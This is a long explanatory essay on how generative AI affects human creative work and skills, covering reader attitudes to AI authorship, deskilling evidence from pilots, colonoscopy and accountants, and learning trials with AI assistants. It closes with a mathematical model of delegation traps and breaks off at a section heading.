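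A program that writes passable sentences removes a real obstacle for people with stories to tell and little skill at prose. But it may also lead to never-skilling, where they publish books without ever learning to write well themselves. Sales figures don't show whether a beginner moves on to harder work or stays dependent on the program.

### When nobody can tell who made it

Scott Robbins, a philosopher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, and Inga Blundell argue in *Losing Our Voice?* (2026) that people cannot protect themselves by abstaining from AI. In their account, a writer who refuses to use AI still can't avoid receiving its output, because she can't recognise it. Her readers can't tell that she abstained, so they start to distrust what they read, including her work. They also value it less because they no longer know whether anyone felt or meant what it expresses. She then has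 less to gain from writing and faces faster, more polished rivals, so she stops writing or turns to AI herself.

There is good evidence that people struggle to recognise AI text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) cites experiments in which people identified it correctly 50 to 52 per cent of the time, about as often as by guessing. People who use AI for writing every day do much better, at least with non-fiction.

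But readers' inability to tell whether AI wrote a book has not yet led to general distrust, judging by Dibia's own study of 863 one- to three-star reviews of Amazon bestsellers. Only 4.4 per cent of reviewers said they suspected that AI had written the book. The rate was 35 per cent for books about generative AI, though that is only 13 of 37 reviews, and below 6 per cent in every other category. Some suspicions rested on solid evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist. Other reviewers used "AI-generated" as an insult for formulaic writing, which human authors also produce. Negative reviews are weak evidence about satisfied readers, who may never have wondered who wrote the book.

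The devaluation step has stronger support. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, published in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*, Raj, Berg and Seamans report 16 experiments with 27,491 people. Participants read short creative writing by ChatGPT. Some believed a person had written it, and others believed AI had written it or helped. Belief in AI involvement lowered ratings by 6.2 per cent on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The researchers tried changing the story's perspective, making the AI seem more human and describing the work as a collaboration, but none of these changes reliably removed the penalty. Readers seem to rate the work lower because they find it less authentic.

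The experiments ended in June 2024, and attitudes may have changed since. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no average penalty for stories labelled as AI. Its 254 participants each read one of two stories of about 200 words, labelled as human, labelled as AI or without an author. But the sample was small and split into three groups, so the study could easily have missed a difference of 6 per cent.

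This preference helps human creators only if people believe the label. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2025), raters who could not tell human from AI text in a blind test strongly favoured text labelled "Human Generated", even when the researchers had put that label on AI text. The preference therefore benefits both people who can prove authorship and people who lie about it. *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI* (Makridis, 2026) concludes that reliable proof of origin becomes economically important if audiences value human work.

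Even a reliable label would not protect every artist. On the stock-image platform, all participants can see which pictures come from AI, and buyers still chose them in large numbers. Pixiv also flags AI posts, yet illustrators there lost attention. Artists can therefore lose customers or viewers even when nobody doubts who made a picture, because many buyers don't mind that a machine made it.

Robbins and Blundell consider an objection to their own argument, that human work might become more valuable, as home-made biscuits did once factories could make perfect ones. They answer that AI can learn to imitate the imperfections. This answer works well for work by strangers on the internet, but less well when people know the maker or can watch the work being done, as at a concert.

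In one of Robbins and Blundell's examples, one author's partner writes her poems and hates technology so much that she knows he would never use AI. She has no reason to distrust his poems or value them less. They suggest that a man less opposed to technology might still compare his poems with everyone else's polished ones and turn to AI. That is plausible, but he would be discouraged by the comparison, not by doubts about who wrote his poems, and the recipient could relieve much of that by telling him that she prefers his own. Robbins and Blundell's conclusion that abstaining from AI cannot protect an individual therefore holds best for people who depend on the judgment of strangers, such as students. A student who writes her own essay may get a lower mark than classmates who use AI, and a teacher may still accuse her of cheating.

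### Whether works become more alike

In the best-known early study, *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories and let some of them request one or several story ideas from GPT-4. Readers found the stories with AI ideas more creative and better written, and the least creative writers gained most. But those stories resembled one another more than the stories people wrote alone. Each writer therefore has a reason to use AI ideas, even though readers would get a narrower range of stories if everyone did.

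That experiment used one model and brief prompts, so some convergence was to be expected. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2024), Padmakumar and He had people write essays with two models. Essays became more alike with a model trained on human feedback, but not with an earlier model without this training. The similarity came mainly from the model's text, while the writers' own sentences stayed as varied as before.

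Studies of larger bodies of work have mixed results. Zhou and Lee (2024) found in *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* that the most novel subjects in AI-assisted art became more novel over time, while average novelty fell. AI images on the stock-image platform clustered around similar features, but there were so many of them that the overall variety of new images rose by 28 to 35 per cent in the 2025 estimates.

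Artists who worked without AI often moved away from the kind of work made with it. Those on the stock-image platform shifted into niches. The Pixiv illustrators most exposed to AI used fewer of the descriptive tags that AI users favoured and drew characters from a wider range of series. This may increase variety, but artists who change subject to avoid AI have lost some freedom to choose what they draw.

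Chakrabarty and colleagues measured how much of the text of bestselling novels consisted of rare expressions found in at most five existing books and nowhere in a huge sample of the internet. Novels with substantial AI text contained more of this borrowed language than novels without any, and among the novels with substantial AI text, those that earned more contained more of it. These novels may differ from one another, but much of what is distinctive in them may still come from earlier writers.

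### Chess and Go

Machines have beaten the best human chess players since 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In December 2022, the website Chess.com announced its hundred-millionth member. That figure counts memberships rather than active players, and pandemic lockdowns and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* helped raise it, but people were clearly still playing chess after 25 years of stronger machines.

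The most famous case of discouragement comes from Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, by four games to one. Lee retired in November 2019, telling the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". He had kept competing for more than three years after the match and had also quarrelled with the Korean Go authorities, so AI may not have been his only reason. The reason he gave concerns the recognition that comes with being the best, which most Go players never had a chance of and so could not lose to AI.

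*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), by Shin, Kim and colleagues, used a Go program to rate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. Professionals made better moves after superhuman programs appeared. They also tried more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these tended to be better than earlier novelties. Because a program did the rating, players who memorised the moves a program recommends would score well whether or not they understood them. Still, the finding is evidence against the idea that a superior machine must make people worse.

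The professionals studied with the program but had to play without it, so they kept practising the whole skill. Such a rule is easy to justify in a game. The philosopher Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles, and a player who lets a machine choose the moves has removed the obstacle. A company that needs a picture for its website has no such reason to insist that a person draw it. Even in chess the rule needs enforcing, because players can secretly consult a program, and online platforms work hard to catch them.

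### Which reasons for creating are under threat

Of the reasons people make creative work, pay is the most clearly under threat, at least in markets where buyers want something usable and care little who made it. The evidence that recognition is under threat is weaker. Pixiv illustrators received fewer bookmarks, which matter to many of them even without money, but open suspicion of human authors still seems uncommon outside a few kinds of book. *The Indirect Disclosure Effect* proposes that creators who use AI for part of their work, and expect a label to reveal it, fear that audiences will overlook their own contribution, and that they change how they use the tool as a result.

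There is little sign that people have stopped making things for their own sake. Pixiv's commercial illustrators cut their uploads by more than the average, so illustrators with nothing to sell presumably cut theirs by less. Some may also have kept drawing without posting the results.

But the three reasons depend on one another. An illustrator who loses her customers can no longer practise all day, however much she loves drawing, because she has to fit it around another job. A society could therefore keep millions of happy amateurs and still lose the highest levels of a skill. Chess has avoided this partly because sponsors and audiences still pay to see people play.

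### Whether effort has value of its own

Edwin Mares, a philosopher in New Zealand and an amateur bird photographer, stood in a puddle for almost an hour waiting for an owl to open its eyes. A friend pointed out that an image generator could produce a very similar picture. In *On the virtues of effort*, Mares replies that people seldom value only the product of their work. They admire difficult acts more than easy ones, and prefer a friend's home-made bread to a factory loaf that tastes the same. He is happy to sharpen his photographs with AI, as long as it remains a tool rather than the real author of the picture.

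Zoë Johnson King, a philosopher at Harvard, agrees up to a point. In The Harvard Gazette's *What is creativity without sweat and tears?*, she argues that the time, thought and emotion people invest in a goal add to the credit they deserve. She wants her papers to be right, and it also matters to her that she wrote them. But she doesn't see effort as an end in itself, and she thinks wasted effort earns no extra credit. People have limited time, so handing over one task may free them for a better one, if they accept that they deserve less credit for the result.

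By that standard, Mares wasted his hour only if all he wanted was a sharp picture of an owl, which the generator could have given him without the wait. If he wanted a record of an owl he had found and waited for, his effort was necessary, because no generated image could be that, however good it looked. The same goes for the man who writes poems for his partner.

Audiences appear to care about effort as well. Todasco and Cesare found that readers who thought a story had taken more effort enjoyed it more, even when it was labeled as written by AI. But people may instead assume that a story took more effort because they enjoyed it.

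Philosophers also disagree about why struggle is good for the person who struggles. Jeff Behrends, whom the Gazette also interviewed, explains that on some theories it is good only because success brings pleasure or satisfies a desire, while on others working for something and succeeding is good however it feels. If only the pleasure counts, a person would lose nothing if a machine supplied it without the work.

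Mathias Risse, who directs a human rights centre at Harvard, values effort for a more practical reason. He thinks anyone can now write a better book with an AI co-author, but that a person still has to judge the result, and he worries that in fifty years it will be harder to persuade people to get the education that judgement requires. This is close to Bainbridge's point about operators who had learned their job by hand.

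## How unused skills fade and new ones are never learned

Professional Go players must compete without the programs they study with, so they stay in practice however good the programs become. Few other jobs have such a rule. A doctor or an accountant can use a program every day for years, and she and her employer might not find out whether she could manage without it until it fails.

The 2026 paper *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* distinguishes people who have a skill from people who are still learning it. The same person can be both, since a veteran programmer is a beginner with a programming library she has never used. Data on how people use AI at work come mostly from skilled workers, while controlled experiments on learning mostly test students and novices. Deskilling can appear only among people who had the skill, and never-skilling only among learners, so evidence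 for one is not evidence for the other.

### What practice maintains

A pilot who lands an airliner by hand uses several abilities at once. She makes small corrections to hold the aircraft on its path while scanning the instruments in a practised order. She keeps track of where the aircraft is, works out what has to happen next, and judges whether the plan still makes sense. She also notices when something is wrong, for instance when the speed indicator shows a speed that is impossible given the engine power and the angle of the nose. To recognise a wrong reading, she has to know roughly what the right one would be.

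These abilities fade at different speeds. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled the results of 53 articles on skills that people had stopped using. People lost more the longer they went without practice, and they lost mental skills faster than physical ones. Skill at continuous movements, such as steering or swimming, can last for decades. People forget procedures with many separate steps much sooner, especially if one step doesn't remind them of the next. People who learn resuscitation on a course, for example, can forget much of it within months.

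People can usually relearn a faded skill more easily than they first learned it. In the 1880s the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited until he had forgotten them, and learned them again. The second time took him less work, even when he could recall very little beforehand. Psychologists call this difference "savings". A rusty pilot may therefore need only a few sessions in a simulator, while someone who never learned to fly needs the whole course and an instructor. Deskilling is easier to reverse than never-skilling, as long as the people who once had the skill are still working or able to teach.

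### Pilots and accountants

Airlines have used reliable automation for decades and test their pilots often. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off different amounts of the automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step, and recognising a failed instrument. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep these mental skills only if they stay mentally involved while the automation flies.

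A larger study found that control of the aircraft suffers too. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, asked 126 airline pilots to fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings a month, strayed further from the ideal path than short-haul pilots did. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience did. Pilots weren't randomly assigned to long-haul or short-haul flying, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The two studies don't really conflict, since a pilot can fly less precisely than she used to and still land safely.

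The accounting case covers a longer period than any experiment with AI. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information systems researcher at the Hanken School of Economics in Helsinki, described it to Scientific American for *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026). A group of accountants had used an automated system that did not use AI for more than ten years. When they lost the system, they found that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Presumably nobody, including the accountants themselves, had noticed the loss while they were still working with the system. Rinta-Kahila and his colleagues studied a single organisation and did not test the accountants' skills before and after, so we can't tell from it how much skill they had lost or how common such losses are. The title of their 2018 paper includes the phrase "methods of recovery", which fits the idea that skilled people can relearn.

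### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The best-known evidence that AI can deskill experts comes from Poland. During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and switched it on for some days and off for others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before the change with examinations done without AI in the three months after it.

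The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this fall of 6 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5, so the true fall could have been small. The 19 doctors averaged more than 27 years of experience, and each had done over 2,000 colonoscopies.

This was an observational study, and the centres' workload changed along with their use of AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which gave the centres room for more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with and without AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and point out that the later group contained more men, who tend to have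 more adenomas. But they had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have shown whether the doctors were hurrying.

In the second period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, a smaller share than they had found without AI a few months earlier. The AI may have only partly made up for a real loss of skill, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed at about 0.06 per examination, but these are so rare that the study could easily have missed a difference.

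Even if AI caused the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. The doctors still did almost half their examinations without AI, so they never stopped practising, and people don't normally forget a skill in three months after using it for 27 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when they used AI. A lapse of attention would still harm patients, but it might disappear much faster than a loss of skill.

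In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may redirect their effort when a machine reliably does part of the job. A doctor who spends less time searching each image might spend more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. That could be an improvement, as long as the hospital makes sure somebody can still search unaided. The Polish study didn't measure whether any other part of the examination got better. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two colleagues called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for proper trials.

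A longer study in Japan found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one centre from January 2021 to December 2023, with AI in half of its examination rooms. They analysed 4,712 patients, matched to make the groups with and without AI alike. In examinations without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before AI arrived got better, and the others stayed about the same. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who had never used AI, so the good ones might have improved even more without it.

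*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, a 2026 letter in *Endoscopy*, disputes the reassuring reading. It points out that the Japanese doctors found more large adenomas without AI, and more than twice as many invasive cancers, and it suggests that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. That would be a problem with how doctors work with AI rather than a loss of skill. Sicker patients may also have ended up in the rooms without AI despite the matching, since an experienced doctor would probably notice most invasive cancers with or without help.

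Neither study is a good reason to remove the AI. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. The detection rate rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent at hospitals that received AI devices and fell slightly at those that did not. The figures for hospitals with devices cover all their examinations, so they can't show how well the doctors would do unaided. According to an editorial published with the study, the greater concern is trainees, because AI could hide a lack of skill until somebody takes the device away.

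### Learning with an AI assistant

The clearest evidence of never-skilling among adults comes from a randomised trial connected with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library none of them had used. Half had an assistant running on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution if asked. All the developers then took a quiz without AI.

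The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the others 67 per cent, according to Anthropic. The second figure is probably a little too high, because the paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill a person most needs to supervise AI that writes code. People without AI ran into more errors while working and had to fix them themselves, which is probably how they learned. The AI group finished only about two minutes faster on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

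Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by what they had done.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
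| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people who used the AI to understand the material averaged about 69 per cent, roughly the same as people without AI. The other 12 AI users averaged about 33 per cent. The groups were tiny, and people chose how to use the AI. Those who relied on it to fix their errors took the longest and scored the lowest, so they may have been struggling from the start. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what people would remember a month later.

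Shen and Tamkin also had trouble stopping participants in the no-AI group from using AI. About 35 per cent of them used it in the first pilot study, and about 25 per cent did in the second, even though the researchers had explicitly warned the second group.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial, with about a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Students who practised with ordinary access to GPT-4 solved 48 per cent more of the practice problems than students without it, but scored 17 per cent lower on a later exam without AI. Another group used a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. These students did even better during practice, and scored about the same on the exam as students who had practised without AI.

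It is harder to establish whether this happens outside experiments. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform with over four million students a year. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require moving parts of a graph on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time spent on word problems fell, relative to graph problems, by 27 per cent among college students, 31 per cent among high-school students and 9 per cent among middle-school students. There was no detectable change among ten-year-olds, who have less freedom to use AI. In college placement tests, response times changed only when the tests were unsupervised.

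Rismanchian and colleagues assessed what students had learned by looking at 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions in supervised placement tests. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems (confidence interval 2 to 44 per cent). Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a student with an 80 per cent chance of success has odds of 4 to 1. A 25 per cent fall would make the odds 3 to 1, which is a 75 per cent chance. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* describes a fall from about 80 to about 60 per cent as a 25 per cent reduction in the odds, but a fall that large would reduce the odds by more than 60 per cent.

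In unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem rose by 85 per cent. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that AI use is the only good explanation for a fall under supervision and a rise without it. But the same pattern could arise if students cheated on unsupervised tests and something else, such as poorer reading, made word problems harder under supervision. Nobody observed the students using AI, and the data on study time and on placement tests come from different groups of students. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and four of its five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns the platform. It supports the Turkish trial but would not establish the effect by itself.

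### When AI helps people learn

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite with an ordinary chatbot. In the experiment, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen group could use AI, and about 70 per cent of them did. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the group allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group's 56.3 per cent. A week later it was still 3.9 points ahead of the control group's 50 per cent, and it also wrote better essays without AI.

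Most of the AI users asked it to explain concepts or worked with it in other ways. Only 9 per cent, a handful of people at most, used it mainly to do the work for them. Their essays received better marks than the control group's while they had AI, but not a week later. This agrees with the developers' experiment on what kind of use helps, and it has the same weakness, since students chose how to use the tool.

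The averages may conflict because the experiments gave people different goals. Shen and Tamkin told developers to work as fast as they could and paid them a flat 150 dollars. Contractor and Reyes told students that learning was their main task and paid them partly according to how well they did. The material probably mattered too, since people can learn a good deal about gene editing by reading a clear explanation but seem to need practice to learn to find errors in code.

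Contractor and Reyes also gave both groups the same amount of time, to measure how much people learn from a fixed period of study. At home, a student who finishes early can do something else, much as the illustrators with an image generator stopped drawing sooner. Students could learn more per minute with AI and still end up knowing less if they studied for less time. The ALEKS data suggest that many do study less.

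Other trials have found that people learn from AI even when they put in less effort. In *Learning not cheating* (2025), Lira and colleagues had people practise writing cover letters with or without an AI tool, then write one unaided. Those who practised with AI wrote better letters, apparently because the tool showed them good examples. In a Harvard physics course, Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that students learned more from a specially designed AI tutor than from a well-taught class. The tutor's designers had given it worked solutions and told it to reveal them one step at a time, so it was not much like an ordinary chatbot.

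Contractor and Reyes point out that evidence from workplaces is mixed. Customer-support agents appear to learn from the suggestions an AI system gives them. Senior patent lawyers who had used an AI drafting tool did better on later work without it, but junior ones did not. A senior lawyer can compare the draft with what she would have written and learn something new, while a junior one may not yet know what to look for. This pattern would be bad for training if it also occurs in other professions, but it is one result from one kind of work.

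An average across all these studies would hide most of the important differences in their results. *LLAMA LIMA*, a 2026 meta-analysis of AI in mathematics learning that its researchers update as new studies appear, gives reasons to expect effects to vary with the AI's purpose, the kind of mathematics, and the length of exposure.

### The comparison with calculators

People also feared that calculators would ruin children's arithmetic, but the evidence is mostly reassuring. Hembree and Dessart (1986) combined 79 studies in *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education* and found that students who used calculators alongside normal teaching generally became better at working with pencil and paper. In fourth grade, however, when children are about nine, sustained calculator use seemed to hold back basic skills. Ellington (2003) pooled 54 later studies in *A Meta-Analysis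 of the Effects of Calculators on Students' Achievement and Attitude Levels in Precollege Mathematics Classes*. Results were best when students could also use calculators during tests. When they could not, results were mixed, but calculators did not hinder skill development.

The calculator studies offer only limited reassurance about AI, because in most of them a teacher decided when children used calculators, and the children still learned to calculate by hand. Rismanchian and colleagues also argue that a calculator does the arithmetic but leaves the student to work out what to calculate, while a chatbot can do both. A pupil who has to find when two trains will meet must set up the equation before she can use a calculator, but she can skip that step by pasting the question into a chatbot.

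Whether people learn a skill before they start using a tool for it can matter more than the tool itself, as with calculators. Children who learned arithmetic first could later leave it to calculators and lose little, and most adults who have forgotten long division don't need it. The same might be true of some of the work AI now does for programmers, though they would have to know in advance which skills they could safely do without.

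### Where future experts would come from

Junior workers learn partly by doing routine work that more experienced colleagues correct. A young lawyer who has drafted a hundred ordinary contracts begins to notice when one is odd. AI is good at many of these tasks, so an employer may no longer need a beginner to do them.

Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that the present gains from AI depend on experts who learned their work before AI existed. It cites a study in which consultants were given a task that AI could not solve correctly. Those who used AI did about 19 percentage points worse than those who didn't, because they trusted its confident wrong answers. Someone who knew the subject better might have caught the mistakes. Yet a memo that a junior analyst wrote with AI can look the same as one she struggled over alone, so the only difference her employer sees is that the second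 took longer.

An employer can also hire experts trained elsewhere. Brookings warns that if every firm in an industry did this, there would eventually be no experts left to hire, and one firm that kept training beginners could not solve the problem alone.

There are signs that firms are hiring fewer beginners. Using payroll records covering millions of American workers, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen estimated in November 2025 that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 16 per cent relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady. In an August 2026 update, they put the gap for young workers at 19 per cent but reported no widespread displacement of workers overall. Brookings also cites a study by Hosseini and Lichtinger, in which firms that adopted AI cut junior hiring sharply compared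 with other firms but kept about as many senior staff.

Remote work is another possible explanation. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI can also be done from home, where beginners are harder to train. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2023), in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, found that software engineers who worked in the same building as their whole team received 22 per cent more feedback on their code. This advantage largely disappeared when offices closed in the pandemic. An employer who finds that juniors learn slowly at home might stop hiring them even without AI. In their original paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found the gap after excluding occupations suited to remote work, which suggests that remote work does not fully explain it. But technology firms also hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, and all these causes are hard to separate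 because they arrived within about three years.

A profession could still train enough experts with fewer junior jobs if AI helps beginners learn faster, as it seems to have done in customer support. But the beginners who get those jobs may practise differently. *When the Scaffold Stays On*, a 2026 study of how people develop elite skills, found that newer cohorts practised in a way that would fit AI assistance, while established participants had not changed in the same way. The data don't prove that AI was the cause.

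Brookings also assumes that AI will still need human experts to direct it in twenty years. That may be wrong, given how quickly AI has improved. If it is, a shortage of experts would do less economic damage, but it would leave fewer people able to judge what AI systems were doing.

### How people might keep their skills

The simplest remedy is regular work without the machine, as Bainbridge suggested for plant operators in 1983. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to encourage manual flying when conditions allow. The finding that pilots with more recent practice fly more precisely supports this advice. Manual flying probably does less for the mental skills Casner and colleagues studied, unless pilots also practise navigating without the usual displays.

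Van de Sande and colleagues propose that doctors spend periods doing routine work or simulations with AI switched off. They also want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately, which would at least reveal any loss of skill. Nobody appears to have tested whether periods without AI preserve skill. The Polish doctors were already doing nearly half their examinations without AI when their detection rate fell, so if the fall was real, alternating alone did not prevent it. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers on that study, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

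The evidence is better for changing how learners get help. The Turkish students who received hints avoided the harm that ordinary access caused, although they did no better on the exam than students without AI. Trying a problem first also seems to help. *Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar et al., 2025) found that adults learned more from AI explanations than from seeing only the right answers, and that those who had attempted the problem before looking benefited most. In a 12-week chess course, students who could ask an AI for tips whenever they liked improved less than students for whom the system decided when to give tips (Poulidis et al., 2025).

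However, such limits work only if people accept them. Both Claude and ChatGPT offer learning modes that explain more and answer less, but a student can leave them with a click. The professor who wrote the Brookings essay says his students want solutions and would abandon a chatbot that gave them questions. Most of the Middlebury students chose to use AI to understand the material, but they knew that they would be tested without it and that their pay depended on the result. In the larger online trial with fractions, where wrong answers carried no penalty, most people with the assistant mainly asked it for answers. An exam or a supervised day of work without AI may therefore do more for learning than a better chatbot, because it gives people a reason to want hints rather than answers.

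Rismanchian and colleagues suggest giving students more problems that they can't easily paste into a chatbot. This takes fewer resources than supervising everyone, but they admit it may not work for long, because newer AI systems can read images and operate a browser. An AI agent may now be able to move a graph that a student had to move by hand in 2023.

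## How reliance and skill loss can feed each other

Someone who practises less because she uses AI will probably lose some skill, but that alone does not make her skill collapse. Suppose a translator gives a machine every third document for the rest of her career. Her skill falls until the practice she still gets makes up for what she forgets, then levels off. It would settle somewhat lower if she gave the machine every second document, and it would come back if she stopped using the machine.

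Her skill can collapse only if the share of work she hands over depends on it. As she falls behind the machine, she hands over more documents, which makes her fall further behind. Even this feedback can be fairly harmless. If she loses 8 points of skill, and the extra delegation takes away another 4, then 2, then 1, and so on, her total loss approaches 16 points. For a collapse, each loss must cause another at least as large.

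Where there is a tipping point, two translators who differ only slightly in skill or habits can end up far apart, one highly skilled and the other dependent on the machine. A year of heavy AI use could also push a translator past that point, and her skills would keep declining after the reason for the heavy use had gone, whereas without a tipping point the effects would wear off once the year was over.

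The experiments described so far each test one part of this loop, such as whether people give up sooner after using AI or learn less when they use it. The claim that these parts combine to form a trap comes from mathematical models.

### A model with two outcomes

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a learner who faces many similar tasks and repeatedly decides how many to give to AI. The model has five quantities.

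- θ (theta) is her skill, from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect work.
- p is the share of tasks she delegates.
- θₐ is the AI's skill on the same scale as hers.
- Δ (delta) is the strength of decay, meaning how fast she loses skill through delegated tasks compared with how fast she gains it through her own.
- κ (kappa) is the speed at which she adjusts her reliance when she sees who does better.

Two equations describe how her skill and her reliance change:

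rate of change of θ = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

rate of change of p = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

In the skill equation, the term (1 − p)(1 − θ) represents learning. She learns only from tasks she does herself, and learns more from them the less skilled she is. The term Δpθ represents decay, which grows with her delegation and her skill. The factor θ(1 − θ) slows all change as her skill nears 0 or 1, which keeps it between them. In the reliance equation, (1 − θ)² is her average error and (1 − θₐ)² is the AI's. She delegates more while her error is larger than the AI's and less once it is smaller.

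If p never changes, her skill settles where learning and decay balance:

θ = (1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp)

Suppose Δ = 2 and the translator always hands over the same share of her documents. If that share is 30 per cent, her skill ends up at 0.7 / 1.3, or about 0.54. If it is half, her skill ends up at 0.33. Her initial skill doesn't affect these results, as long as it is above zero.

Huang and Vishnoi prove that when p responds to performance, there are two stable outcomes. In one she becomes perfectly skilled and delegates nothing, and in the other she has no skill and delegates everything. A boundary divides the starting points that lead to each. With θₐ = 0.5 and Δ = 2, it passes through the point where her skill is 0.5 and she delegates a third of her tasks. There she is exactly as good as the AI, so she has no reason to change her reliance, and her learning balances her decay. This balance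 is unstable because if she delegates slightly more, her skill slips below the AI's, which leads her to delegate even more.

One of the examples Huang and Vishnoi plot is a learner who starts with a skill of 0.4, delegates 30 per cent of her tasks, and adjusts with κ = 3. Solving their equations numerically gives this path:

| Share delegated | Skill |
|---|---|
| 30% (start) | 0.40 |
| 40% | 0.43 (highest point) |
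| 50% | 0.41 |
| 65% | 0.35 |
| 90% | 0.23 |
| 100% (end) | 0 |

She improves at first because she still does most of the work herself. But the AI remains better than she is, so she delegates more, and once she delegates about 40 per cent, her practice no longer makes up for the decay. Her skill never reaches 0.5, the level at which she would have begun to rely on the AI less. If she had started by delegating 20 per cent, her reliance would have peaked at about 25 per cent, and her skill would have passed 0.5 and kept rising. For someone with her initial skill, the boundary between these two outcomes is a starting delegation of about 24 per cent.

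She would not learn from her results that her skill was declining. Her average error, counting both her own work and the AI's, starts at about 0.33 and stays below that throughout the decline, ending at 0.25. Huang and Vishnoi prove that someone who starts out worse than the AI will eventually do worse with it than she would have done without it. This happens, at the latest, by the time she would have caught up with the AI by working without it.

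That comparison favours practice without AI more than it seems to, because in the model everyone who practises that way eventually becomes perfect. With the AI's skill of 0.5, the dependent learner still ends up producing better work than she could alone at the start. If her own skill would have levelled off at 0.45, delegating everything would have led to better work, but she would no longer have been able to work without the AI or check what it did.

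### Why better AI can make the trap larger

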